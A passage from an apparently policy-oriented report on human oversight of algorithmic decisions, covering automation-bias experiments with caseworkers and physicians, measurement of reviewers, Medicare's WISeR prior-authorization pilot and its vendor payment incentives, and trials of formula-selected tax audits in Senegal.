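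Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent of the questions right. Chatbot suggestions raised the average by 21 percentage points, and by 27 points when the chatbot was at least 96 percent accurate. The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions on 35 questions, mostly hard ones, on which the control group scored 38 percent. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy on these by 18 points, which implies that caseworkers caught only about one in five wrong suggestions. The harm was worst on the easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, as caseworkers who could have answered correctly by themselves gave up the right answer.

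Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its true accuracy. They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between better and worse chatbots. An agency that monitored only agreement would therefore have learned nothing about the chatbot's quality. An average improvement can also mislead. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers with a headline accuracy gain of 40 percent, which does not show what happens when a suggestion is wrong.

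These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. Gosciak and colleagues kept this group in the main results because including distracted caseworkers probably reflects real working conditions better.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by researchers in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians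 scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

A warning about the particular case may help more than a general course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 trained physicians on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models, so it would not flag a mistake that all of them shared.

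Showing the software's sources is another popular remedy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions unaided, then showed them an AI answer with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

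The citations helped when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that citations are a poor substitute for independent information because the software chooses them. Chanda and colleagues do not regard the overall pattern as automation bias, since the physicians resisted the wrong advice in nearly two-thirds of these 48 cases.

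### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also reject advice they should follow. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Doctors have similar trouble. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

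The European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, led an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants were human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

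The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

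Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its prejudice. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

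Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments on public administration in which participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The first two studies found no automation bias, since participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second study, however, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, possibly because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more careful. If selective adherence occurs in a benefits office, reviewers will correct the software's errors about some claimants more often than about others, and a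 single catch rate will not show the difference.

Experienced officials may also be poor at choosing when to disagree with an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working paper version. So some judges can correct the algorithm, but giving every judge the same power to override it does not identify which ones can.

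### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Adding even a token reviewer can exempt a decision from the rules on solely automated decisions. Green argues that all 41 documents assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which they mostly cannot. Studies have found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations of the output can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more.

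Green concludes that oversight rules make it easier to adopt bad software. If an agency does not trust a system to act without frequent correction, it should improve the system or stop using it. Adding a reviewer reassures the public without removing the fault. Green applies this to the sentencing case *Loomis*, in which the court relied partly on the fact that the sentence would have been the same without the risk score. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's doubts about the score's accuracy.

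Oversight rules can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective was an obvious person to punish, but others had chosen the system, so in Bovens's terms the wrong actor gave the account.

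The child welfare study is the best evidence against Green's pessimism, because it concerns real decisions by trained staff. According to the study, workers may behave differently when they face an allegation about a real child than when they answer questions in a laboratory. Most of the experiments on language models used written cases, so their results may exaggerate how readily professionals defer. But the child welfare workers had an advantage over reviewers who see only what the software shows them, because they could compare the score with a correct record.

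Another reply is that assisted people often do better than unaided ones, as the caseworkers and skin specialists did. An agency could reasonably prefer a fallible official with software to one without it. This is a good argument for using the software, but it does not justify presenting the official as a safeguard against the software's errors.

Green wants machines supervised, and proposes that an agency should have to publish a written case for using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, including evidence that reviewers can do their job. The public or an elected body should approve that case before the algorithm is used. The evidence would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. Such experiments are harder to arrange than adding a line to a procurement document, and may not predict how reviewers perform in a busy office. An agency could partly address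 the second problem by testing reviewers beforehand and measuring their performance again during the pilot. Green also holds that even excellent review cannot justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct way to measure how a recommendation changes a reviewer's decision is to have her record one before she sees it. Chanda and colleagues could count how often physicians changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones, only because they had recorded the physicians' initial answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first also reduces over-reliance, and Green considers the method promising. But it offers limited protection, because the physicians in Chanda's study abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. It also makes the reviewer do the whole job by hand, which removes most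 of the time saved. An agency could require it for a random one in twenty cases and still learn how its reviewers behave.

Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. The agency puts fictitious renewals with known errors among the real ones and counts how many the official corrects. The Los Angeles and Pakistan experiments used the same method and showed that it can reveal failures that don't show up in an agreement rate. They did not test whether regular planted cases make reviewers more careful over several months. The agency also needs to plant enough cases. By the arithmetic for clean trials, an official who catches all of 30 planted errors could still plausibly miss almost one in ten. The agency must also vary the cases, because an official who learns to recognise the fakes will give them special attention.

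In a blind second review, another official decides a sample of real cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first official's decision. The sample must include cases in which the first official agreed with the software, or the review will miss errors that both made, as the second opinions in Utah could have done. This review can distinguish between the two offices that each agreed with their software 98.6 percent of the time. In 200 such cases of agreement from each office, an accurate second official could expect to find about nine errors in the overworked office and probably none in the careful one. The evidence for this method comes mainly from research, where it is standard for graders not to know which group a participant belonged to. Two officials with the same training may misunderstand the rules in the same way, so someone outside the agency should decide a few of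 the cases.

Agencies can easily collect each reviewer's override rate, but the rates are easy to misread. The bail study supports measuring reviewers individually, since a citywide average would have hidden the few judges whose overrides were good. It also shows that the agency has to check whether each override was right. An official who changes 2 percent of 200 renewals has made only four overrides, too few to judge her by. Green suggests also tracking overrides for racial disparities, which would help detect selective adherence. He opposes treating frequent disagreement as proof of meaningful review, because an official can meet a quota by changing correct decisions. Supervisors could also use the rates to penalize staff who disagree with the software, which would discourage honest review.

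The evidence for caseload limits is plausible but mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent). Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. An agency therefore cannot get a safe caseload from the research, but it could find one during a pilot by planting the same kinds of error at different workloads and seeing when reviewers begin to catch a smaller share of them.

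## Vendor incentives and outside scrutiny: the Medicare prior-authorization pilot

A reviewer may accept a wrong refusal because of automation bias, or because her employer earns money from it. Critics of a Medicare pilot in six US states fear that the financial incentive will have this effect. In the pilot, technology companies decide whether certain procedures meet Medicare's rules, and they receive a share of the money their refusals save.

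The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in January 2026 and plans to continue it until the end of 2031. It tests prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers use this widely, including those that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Original Medicare. Original Medicare, in which the government pays for each service, had required prior authorisation for only a few services.

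CMS had reasons to try the pilot. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25 percent of US health spending. It also cites an earlier Medicare trial of prior authorisation for routine ambulance journeys, whose evaluators found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. The services CMS chose for the pilot include skin substitutes, which doctors apply to chronic wounds. Original Medicare's spending on these rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

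### Thirteen services in six states

The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one vendor per state. CMS's founding notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), listed fifteen services, but CMS has postponed deep brain stimulation and a procedure that relieves pressure on the spine. The remaining thirteen are five kinds of nerve stimulator, epidural steroid injections for pain, surgical lesions in nerve tracts, fusion of neck vertebrae, repair of fractured vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, incontinence devices, the diagnosis and treatment of impotence, and skin substitutes in regions that have coverage rules for them.

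CMS looked for services with published coverage rules and a history of suspected waste or fraud. To protect patients, it excluded inpatient-only services, emergency department care, and services for which a delay would pose a substantial risk. These exclusions remove the most dangerous delays, but the stakes are still not low, since a patient with a fractured vertebra can spend weeks in pain while waiting, and nobody can undo that later.

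The pilot is also large. KFF found that about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the listed services in 2024, whereas the first phase of Doctronic's pilot in Utah covered 250 patients.

Private insurers under contract to CMS process Medicare claims, each in its own region. CMS picked test states whose claims contractor also serves states outside the pilot, so that evaluators can compare test states with others under the same contractor. Among other criteria, CMS favoured states that had spent heavily on the listed services, rather than choosing by lottery, so the savings there may be larger than other states could expect.

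The comparison states are essential because CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide on the day the pilot began. CMS expected the change to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 percent, and they had accounted for 83 percent of 2024 spending on the listed services. Without the comparison states, anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 would credit the vendors with savings that came from the price cut.

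CMS runs the pilot under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which also sets the test for national expansion. The health secretary must find that expansion would reduce spending without reducing the quality of care, or improve quality without increasing spending, and that it would not deny or limit coverage or benefits. CMS's chief actuary must also certify that expansion would not raise net spending. If these conditions are met, the secretary can expand the pilot by issuing a formal rule. This test is much firmer than the usual promise that evidence will guide wider use. But the founding notice lets CMS add services in later years of the trial, so the pilot could grow considerably before anyone has to apply the test.

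### One request from submission to appeal

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient an epidural steroid injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), she can send a request to Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, or to the claims contractor, which forwards it. The vendor checks that the patient, the doctor and the procedure fall within the pilot. Its software and clinicians then compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects a decision within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

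If the vendor approves the request, the doctor receives a tracking number to put on the bill. The approval lasts 120 days, and Medicare normally pays. Before refusing, the vendor must have a clinician review the request and confirm that it does not meet the rules. The vendor must explain a refusal in detail, and the doctor may resubmit the request as often as she likes. When resubmitting, she can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition, but that clinician also works for the vendor, and the vendor makes the new decision.

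At this point the patient cannot appeal to anyone else. Medicare's appeals process applies to claims for payment, so the doctor would have to give the injection, submit a bill that the contractor is bound to deny, and then appeal the denial. Someone must therefore risk the cost of the treatment first. A clinic might take that risk for an injection, but probably not for a nerve stimulator, which KFF found cost Medicare about $17,200 on average in 2024.

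The doctor can also treat the patient without requesting prior authorization. The contractor then holds the bill while the vendor requests the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the vendor decides within three days of receiving them. CMS calls prior authorization voluntary because doctors can skip it, but the vendor reviews the treatment either way. The main way to avoid review is an exemption, which CMS planned to introduce in July 2026 for doctors who had submitted at least ten requests and had 90 percent of them approved.

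### What a refusal is worth to the vendor

A vendor earns nothing by approving a request. For a refusal that stands, CMS pays it

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is the average amount Medicare pays in the area for a visit that includes the procedure. The discount, d, is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it so that vendors do not profit from savings Medicare was already making. The vendor receives 25 percent of what is left. The quality multiplier, q, is based on measures such as the accuracy and speed of the vendor's decisions.

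The table applies this to a nerve stimulator with B = $16,000 and d = 10 percent. Both numbers are invented, but the quality percentages come from CMS.

| Vendor's decision | Quality score | Multiplier | Payment to vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the request | Any | n/a | $0 |
| Refuses, and the refusal stands | 85–100% | 100% | $3,600 |
| Refuses, and the refusal stands | 60–84% | 95% | $3,420 |
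| Refuses, and the refusal stands | Below 60% | 90% | $3,240 |
| Refuses, then approves a resubmission made within 120 days | Any | n/a | $0 |
| Refuses, and the patient or doctor wins on appeal | Any | n/a | $0, after repaying anything received |

A vendor that correctly refused 100 of these requests and had a good quality score would earn $360,000. If it also refused so many valid requests that its score fell below 60 percent, its payment would drop to $3,240 per refusal, but it would still earn more overall if just twelve of the wrongful refusals stood. These figures leave out the cost of the reviews and any further penalty from CMS.

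Reversals do little to weaken the vendor's incentive to refuse requests. A vendor that loses an appeal returns the payment it received for the refusal, leaving it roughly where it would have been had it approved the request at the start. A resubmission creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the vendor loses that payment if it now approves the request. If the doctor waits more than 120 days to resubmit, CMS treats the request as a new one, so the vendor can approve it and apparently still keep the payment for the earlier refusal.

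Medicare's ordinary claims contractors have no such interest, since CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. GAO, Congress's auditor, drew this contrast in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It noted that Medicare's recovery auditors are paid a share of the overpayments they find, but they examine only claims that Medicare has already paid. Their mistakes can cost a clinic money, but the patient has already had the treatment.

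### Why CMS thinks the payments are safe

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the government's case. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and CMS audits whether decisions follow the coverage rules. A vendor can earn only one payment per patient for a given procedure, however often the doctor resubmits, and it pays for every review itself. CMS argues that these terms reward vendors for getting the decision right the first time. Besides applying the quality multiplier, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment altogether or remove the vendor from the pilot.

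The argument about costs is strongest for cheap procedures. If Medicare pays $600 for an injection and the discount is again 10 percent, the vendor earns at most $135 from a refusal, and paying clinicians to review a few resubmissions could use that up. The argument is weaker when a refusal is worth $3,600. It also assumes that doctors will resubmit, but some will give up or choose another treatment.

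Removal from the pilot is a more serious threat, since a vendor could lose years of income. But each state has only one vendor, so CMS would have to find a replacement or suspend the pilot there. CMS must also know that the vendor's refusals were wrong, which makes its audits the most important safeguard. If auditors find wrongful refusals quickly and CMS acts on them, the small payment reductions for poor quality matter much less.

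CMS's own actuary warned that vendors would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot. The chief actuary would have to certify the pilot's effect on spending before any national expansion.

### What the lawsuit brought out

The actuary's warning became public because of a lawsuit. In January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the vendors' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. It sued CMS in March and published about 1,000 pages of records in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

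The records show that CMS launched the pilot even though one vendor, Innovaccer, was not ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told the agency that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. The company blamed changing requirements and a lack of time. CMS kept the start date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was complete. In April, the company still had not finished some features.

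Innovaccer had no financial motive to approve requests automatically, since it earns nothing from approvals. Automatic approval also didn't ensure prompt treatment, because doctors still needed tracking numbers. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one doctor reported waiting more than a month and a half for a number while patients' operations were cancelled. Another had watched three patients cry as they waited for word on repairs to fractured vertebrae. While automatic approval lasted, Ohio's results could show a lot about the paperwork but nothing about how well the software judged requests.

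Two other vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Washington's vendor Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* puts one Washington contractor's approval rate at 47 percent up to 30 March.

CMS picked these services because it suspected that many of the procedures were unnecessary, so a high refusal rate does not prove that a vendor was wrong. Figures from Texas are better evidence. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that the vendor there initially approved about 62 percent of requests, and that the rate rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the refusals. If both figures describe the same requests, more than half of the initial refusals were later reversed.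 Some of those requests may have lacked only a document, but the patients still had to wait.

Vendors also missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, described the letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

| Vendor | What CMS raised | Vendor's reply |
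|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late, compressed start and said the faults did not affect clinical review |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working a month after it was due, despite an extension | No written reply in the released records |
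| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of refusal that raised questions | No written reply in the released records |

Hanson pointed out that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. The doctors who completed the Ohio survey may also have been the ones with the worst experiences. In April, Sen. Maria Cantwell's office published a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that gives a broader picture of the delays. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks.

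The records contain much less about the software. EFF's published list of what it received includes the contracts, the payment rules, a guide to CMS's audits and 66 companies' applications to take part. It includes no tests for accuracy or bias and no audit results, so outsiders still cannot tell how often a vendor's software is wrong, although they can now calculate what the vendor earns from a refusal.

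### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

The first independent study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a database of more than 310 million patient records. HealthDay (2026) reported that they compared the six pilot states with all other states and the District of Columbia, before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026). Their estimate of the pilot's effect is the change in the pilot states minus the change elsewhere.

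Visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the other states, or about 110 a month in the average pilot state. Visits for the other listed services fell by 19.5 percent, or about 56 a month. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the researchers found no significant change for services that do not yet require approval. A wider decline in such treatment would probably have affected those services too, so the approval requirement is the most likely cause.

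Neprash said the study cannot show whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. The researchers counted procedures that took place, so a 15 percent fall would look the same in their data whether the missing injections were all useless or all needed. To tell the difference, independent doctors could do a blind second review of a random sample of refused requests, and researchers could follow the patients to see whether their pain or mobility got worse.

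Even then, the refused requests would account for only part of the fall. Some doctors may have stopped recommending the procedures because of the paperwork. Other patients were still waiting when the study ended. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* gives the results by quarter: injections were about 21 percent lower from January to March, but only 9 percent lower from April to June. This recovery is consistent with vendors clearing their backlogs, though doctors may also have learned what the vendors wanted. The fall in the other services barely changed, from 21 to 18 percent.

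Some patients may also have crossed state lines. An Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove a total of ten hours to get an injection approved said he might go to Kansas in future, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Each patient who does this lowers the count in a pilot state and raises it in a comparison state, so the study could overstate how much care people gave up.

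The results therefore address only part of the legal test for expansion. Fewer procedures should reduce spending, although CMS must subtract the vendors' share and its own costs from the savings. The study does not establish whether quality suffered.

### Who obtained the facts and who acted on them

CMS knew of the problems first. Its claims contractors sent it regular status reports, and it began writing to vendors within weeks of the launch. It is also the only body that has changed how the pilot works. It postponed the two services, demanded corrective action plans and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer. Zyter told the agency that it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. Later, CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective plan because it had missed the 72-hour limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026)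 called this an early test of the agency's ability to oversee such companies.

But CMS was also judging the results of its own decision to launch on time, and did much of this out of public view. When a Seattle radio station reported the Virtix order in July, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* described the order as the agency's first acknowledgement that the pilot was failing. The lawsuit later revealed that CMS had been sending vendors similar complaints since the winter.

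Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have sent the notice that created the pilot to Congress, as the Congressional Review Act requires for new rules before they take effect. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance and that coverage rules had not changed. GAO rejected both arguments in May 2026. It found that the notice in effect transfers decisions from the claims contractors to vendors that use new technology and earn money by reducing spending, which could change which claims Medicare pays. GAO did not assess whether any vendor had wrongly refused coverage.

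GAO had no power to stop the pilot, but its decision allowed Congress to use a faster repeal process that senators could not filibuster. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up the repeal. Even if both chambers had passed it, the president would have had to sign it.

The House Appropriations Committee has tried twice to block funding for the WISeR pilot. Congress left the committee's first amendment, from September 2025, out of the final spending law. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reported that on 9 June 2026 the committee adopted by voice vote a second amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal funds on WISeR or anything similar in Original Medicare. The committee had a Republican majority, so opposition to the pilot included Republicans. The bill containing the second amendment stalled, and a temporary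 spending law left the pilot running.

Congress has the power to end the pilot, but its members had poor information when they voted. CMS declined several congressional requests to publish the contracts and applications, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In a June letter, Rep. Suzan DelBene and other members complained that CMS had still released no comprehensive data (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). They were concerned partly because private Medicare plans often reverse their refusals on appeal. The Senate voted about two months before EFF published the first records. Better evidence might not have changed a party-line vote, but senators could have debated the contracts' actual terms.

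The courts have so far helped outsiders obtain information without ruling on the pilot itself. The law that authorises such trials bars judges from reviewing their selection, design and scope. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that EFF's lawsuit seeks only records, not a halt to the pilot. The lawsuit has still produced more documents than Congress obtained. But the September release, which consisted largely of records from the first few months, came too late for patients to use in contesting refusals in January.

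Journalists found some of the facts sooner, including the Texas approval rates and the order to Virtix. The advocacy outlet More Perfect Union traced Virtix's ownership to two private equity firms. It also reported on Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain. The vendor refused his injection after three weeks and approved it four weeks later. The pilot's opponents could cite such reports, but the payment formula did not change.

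### The position in December 2026

The pilot is still running in all six states, and vendors earn a share of the savings from care they refuse to approve. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, so opponents could try to add a ban on funding the pilot to the next spending law. A ban should be easier to pass after Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, but President Trump could still veto it.

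The pilot could also grow. In an internal planning document from June 2025, included in EFF's first release, CMS considered adding services for which vendors would have to decide "on a more urgent or emergent basis". The examples were air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria. CMS listed these as possibilities before the pilot began. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering any changes to the list of services.

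Adding such services would remove the exclusions that limit the harm from a slow or mistaken decision. A cancer patient whose treatment starts several weeks late may lose the chance of a cure, which is worse than the pain of waiting that long for a back injection. If a drug has no public coverage criteria, the doctor would also have no published rule to cite when contesting a refusal.

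## Field trials of automated inspection, audit selection and checks on officials

A refusal in Medicare's pilot takes effect unless the doctor contests it, but software that picks firms for inspection has no effect on a firm until an official acts on its output. A trial of such software therefore has to measure what the officials did as well as how well the software predicted. The same is true of software that checks officials, who may also be able to switch it off.

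### From a flag to changed conduct

Inspection software uses data, such as tax returns, to flag a firm. An official then examines the firm, establishes a violation and imposes a sanction, and the firm changes its conduct. The process can fail at any step. For example, a dirty restaurant stays dirty if the inspector goes elsewhere or visits on the one day the kitchen is clean, if the city never collects the fine, or if the fine costs the owner less than hiring a cleaner.

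The number of firms that end up complying is

N × a × e × f × s × c.

N is the number of firms flagged, and a is the share of them that are breaking the rules. Officials examine a share e of these offenders and establish a violation in a share f of those they examine. A share s of these violations leads to a sanction, and a share c of the sanctioned firms then comply. The percentages in the table are invented.

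| Step | Share that gets through | Firms left |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the firm | n/a | 1,000 |
| Firm is breaking the rules | 80% | 800 |
| Official examines it | 60% | 480 |
| Official establishes a violation | 75% | 360 |
| Agency imposes a sanction | 50% | 180 |
| Firm complies afterwards | 50% | 90 |

Software that flagged only offenders would raise the final number from 90 to about 113, while examining every offender the existing software flagged would raise it to 150. An agency in this position would gain more by sending inspectors to more of the flagged cases than by buying better software.

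Many reported successes concern only the first few steps. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes a customs algorithm in Paraguay that raised the share of inspected shipments containing fraud from 18 to 73 percent, while cutting full inspections by about 70 percent. At those rates, officers who once found 180 frauds in 1,000 inspections would find 219 in 300. Honest importers clearly benefit from fewer inspections, but these figures don't show whether dishonest importers paid their penalties or stopped cheating.

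### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose which firms to audit, with few fixed rules. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe working with the tax authority to let a formula choose about half of the cases. The formula looked for mismatches between sources, such as a firm declaring lower sales than customs and government payment records implied, and for figures that were odd compared with similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. Mismatches counted for more, because a low margin may only mean that the firm is badly run.

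The researchers preferred a formula to machine learning because inspectors could understand it and the authority had few digital records of past audits. In an early test, a machine-learning model predicted past evasion about as well as the formula's indicators.

Inspectors first proposed their own cases, without knowing which firms the formula chose. The researchers then added the same number of high-scoring firms from each tax office. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the trial's public registration, lists 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from the office. The short audits include 202 chosen at random. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms.

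Inspectors could see which cases came from "new methods", but not whether those cases were chosen by the formula or at random. The head of the authority urged them to work through their lists in the order given, but could not ensure they did. The law also prevented the researchers from changing inspectors' financial incentives.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out tax audits selected by a formula than audits they had chosen themselves. The formula's audits also detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Another version of the paper puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89 percent. The 47 percent figure appears in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), whose results World Bank analysts reproduced. Few outsiders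 could repeat that check because most of the tax records are confidential.

The 2022 draft, which relied on incomplete audit records, had made the formula look much better. Its overall summary put the gap in audits started at about four points, and it found that evasion as a share of turnover was similar under both methods. If the authority had based its decision on those early results, it might have concluded that the formula was nearly as good as its inspectors.

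An inspector might ignore a case chosen by a formula because she is protecting a firm, because she resents the interference, or because she knows the case is poor. The third explanation has the most support here. Inspectors chose firms with 53 percent higher declared turnover on average, and the same rate of evasion yields more money from a larger firm. In the draft, the formula did better than inspectors where outside data such as customs records were available, and worse where they were not. Such data existed for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

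Knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because inspectors in the draft opened fewer of the cases the formula selected, even among firms of similar size. An inspector who dislikes an assigned case may also search it less thoroughly, which would make the formula look worse than it was. The trial measured the formula and the inspectors together. The authority could have separated them by giving some cases to a team that did not know how the cases were selected.

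In another Senegalese experiment, by contrast, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that a rule valued property for tax better than officials using their discretion. They attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge, not collusion. Taxpayers facing the same bill did not mind whether an algorithm had set it. The two experiments may differ because officials know more about the firms they audit than about the value of individual houses. A valuation rule also produces the valuation itself, whereas officials must still carry out the audits that a formula selects.

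### Bogus firms in India

Under a value added tax, a firm pays tax on its sales minus the tax it has already paid on its purchases. A bogus firm exists only on paper and helps genuine firms lower their tax by supplying invoices for purchases that never happened. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) cited media estimates that bogus firms cost about $300 million in Delhi alone. The project's funder, Economic Development & Institutions, described a plan to train a model on five years of Delhi's tax returns, check its predictions in the field, and then run a randomised trial.

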